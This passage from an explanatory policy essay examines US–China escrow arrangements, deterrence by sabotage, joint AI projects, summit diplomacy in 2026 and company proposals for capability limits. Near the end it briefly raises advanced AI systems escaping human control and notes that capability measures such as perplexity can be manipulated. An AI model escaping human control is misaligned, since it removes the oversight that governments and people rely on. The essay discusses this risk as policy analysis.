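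The two states could prepare the slowest parts of an escrow arrangement while the lead was still small. They could choose a host country, register their chips, draft terms that would take effect when a model reached an agreed level of ability, and work together on inspection methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) weighs the risk that joint research would leak secrets or help a rival catch up, and finds that work on verification may be particularly suitable. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons.

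Preparations could also cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules for AI-designed weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons were close. A sudden offer of escrow could have the same effect, so it would be safer to raise the idea in routine talks, as a measure that would apply to both countries.

### How much reassurance China would need

An escrow could prevent an attack without removing all of China's fears. In the game described earlier, the weaker state attacked only if it thought the chance of domination was above 20 per cent. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then gain it, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to dominate China. The chance of domination is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, so China attacks. If even a leaky, undersized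 escrow lowers the last estimate from 80 to 60 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 18 per cent and China waits.

This is the strongest part of Patell and Guest's case, because they think real governments will be uncertain in this way. But the uncertainty may not last. If further progress in AI raised the first two figures to 90 per cent each, the same escrow would leave a 49 per cent chance of domination. To keep China from attacking, the escrow would have to bring the last figure down to about 25 per cent. The states would need to strengthen the escrow as the danger became clearer, just as the leading state was losing interest in it.

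### Objections to an escrow

Some Americans would object that their country should not make concessions to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would make them for its own benefit, since even a war that it won would be extremely damaging. They note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. Bucknall and colleagues describe how it also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Patell and Guest's reply depends on how likely a preventive war is, which experts disagree widely about. If American retaliation would deter China anyway, the United States would gain little from the concessions.

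The worry about further demands is harder to answer. Patell and Guest accept that a state able to bind itself may face pressure to make promises it should refuse. They would limit commitments to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but the United States and China disagree about what sovereignty means for Taiwan. China regards the island as its territory, and the United States sells it weapons. An escrow agreement would have to specify whether American military help for Taiwan was a breach. If it was, China could use the deposit to keep the United States out of a war over the island, but otherwise China might think the agreement left out the conflict it cared about most.

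A fixed list of breaches that neither side could extend alone would give some protection against new demands. China could still threaten to leave the agreement unless the United States accepted a longer list. The United States could make the same threat, but it would have less leverage if it had more to lose than China if the agreement collapsed.

Critics could also object that escrow gives a rival power over the American economy. This is a serious objection to the mutual veto, under which China could stop American chips by refusing to renew their licences. It is weaker against a bond, because a custodian would decide whether it was forfeited and most American chips would stay in the United States. Aarne and Petrie also propose limiting enforcement hardware to specialised AI chips, which would leave out people's phones and computers, and having states put protections against abuse into law.

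A recent dispute shows how strongly the American government resists outside influence over the AI it uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for assurances that the government would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

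According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

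A government that sees an American supplier as a risk of this kind would be very unlikely to let China stop its military chips. The comparison is imperfect, because the government would negotiate a treaty itself and China would accept limits in return. But a bond of civilian chips seems much easier to accept than a lock, because it gives nobody a say over military models as long as the United States keeps its word.

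Other countries might object that escrow would entrench the two strongest powers. If Washington and Beijing controlled the best chips and wrote the rules for them, they could use those rules against everyone else. Aarne and Petrie would require a range of states to consent to any change in common rules, and they suggest that such an agreement could give more countries access to AI and some influence over it. But each additional state with a veto would make the rules harder to update.

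States outside the agreement could also cause problems. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and might fear an American lead as much as China does, so a promise to China alone would not remove Russia's motive to attack. The United States could extend the promise to every nuclear power without adding custodians. An outsider that was catching up while the two signatories held back would be harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie point out that no country can yet make the most advanced chips alone, which gives the signatories and their allies some control over outsiders. That control will weaken as more countries learn to make them.

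### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The deterrence by sabotage mentioned earlier was proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state's rivals might begin by secretly hacking its training run and, if that failed, go as far as bombing the data centre.

Such deterrence needs no treaty, custodian or shared hardware, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think it already describes the situation between the great powers. But it works only if rivals notice a dangerous project while they can still stop it. The leader could put its data centres underground or spread them out. A rival might also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, and an attack on an American data centre could start the war that both sides wanted to avoid.

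The two approaches differ most over trust. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that states could earn trust by demonstrating restraint. In practice, the threat of sabotage might persuade a leading state to accept escrow, since it would have much less reason to deposit anything if nobody could sabotage it.

### Restraint without deposits

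The United States could also demonstrate restraint without depositing anything. Patell and Guest suggest several ways to start:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how AI systems should behave.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint and adopt a policy against first strikes.
- The Pentagon could stop using a waiver that lets it tell only a few members of Congress about some secret weapons programmes, if AI helped to develop the weapons.
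- Congress could narrow the exceptions that let a president delay telling it about covert operations, or tell only eight of its leaders.

These measures are cheap and could begin now, but a later government could reverse most of them, and China could not check how the most secret programmes worked. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be inadequate alone but several together might be enough. Regular diplomacy would help by showing whether American intentions were changing, although private assurances prove little because giving them requires no sacrifice. An escrow would add a material loss to these measures, and they could in turn reduce the deposit China demanded.

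### Shared development or a halt

If the two countries developed their most advanced models together, neither would gain a lead from them. Aarne and Petrie describe a shared international project, with hardware checks to make sure nobody was doing similar work elsewhere. They call the project a significant political demand but think something like it could grow out of model sharing or mutual vetoes.

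Rivals have run large scientific projects together. Bucknall and colleagues mention the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that is nine years behind schedule. Those projects let countries share costs that were too high for any one of them. The United States can afford to develop AI alone, so it would be sharing its lead mainly to avoid a conflict. Even with identical models, the country with more chips could run more copies and use them to build more weapons.

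A halt to the most advanced development, as in the MIRI draft treaty, would also prevent a decisive lead. Escrow would let both states keep building more powerful systems and would do little to stop those systems from escaping human control, so someone who considers loss of control the greater danger should prefer a halt. But a halt would need far more intrusive inspections than escrow, and it would give up benefits that both countries want.

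A pause would also require each side to believe that the other had stopped. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse report that Vice President JD Vance, when asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, said he did not know, because China might not pause too. A bond seems easier to start, since the leader could make the first deposit without giving up its lead.

### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

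The two governments first held dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

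A new dialogue on AI followed President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the talks planned for September would be the first official ones in Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI. After President Xi's state visit to Washington later in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

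ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House's version beside the Chinese one. The two are almost the same, but the White House's refers to "Super Intelligence" throughout. The White House said the leaders had agreed on this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version refers to AI. Trump uses the term for AI in general, whereas researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than people. An escrow agreement that took effect at a certain level of ability would have to define such a term.

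An incident channel could help prevent a false alarm, but it would not bind either side. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that, without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". An escrow would need the same agencies.

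Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

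Trump's position has shifted. He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, then said in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's position. A small bond might satisfy Trump's condition about China, since the United States would stay ahead. A large escrow would require compulsory inspections and new laws, which would be much harder to reconcile with his opposition to regulation.

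### How China sees the talks

Xi has publicly favoured cooperation but has not mentioned deposits. During the September visit he urged the two countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other" and to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Escrow is a way for rivals to guard against each other, so Chinese officials might accept it more readily as part of a wider deal on trade and technology.

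After the May summit, an assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising. A second Fudan assessment noted that trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks, and predicted that the talks would focus on export controls and the governance of models. China might therefore make access to American chips a condition of any agreement. The United States could provide that access at a neutral data centre instead of exporting the chips, so that it could cut China off after a breach.

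Washington, however, tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators had predicted more controls before the September summit and argued that these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They also said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. If Chinese leaders believe this, they may not think they need protection from an American lead. China would also lose less by leaving an agreement if it made all its own chips.

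### Limits proposed by the companies

American companies have begun to discuss their own limits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limit could rise over time, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each level. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely options.

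Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected measuring perplexity to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text.

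An escrow would face the same disagreement about measurement if its deposits or return dates depended on a model's ability. The two companies share a government and an interest in avoiding a disaster, and they still disagree about how to measure ability. Washington and Beijing would also each have a reason to prefer a test that made its own position look better. They might do better to start with something easier to count, such as the chips each side owned, and add tests of ability once their inspectors had worked together for a while.
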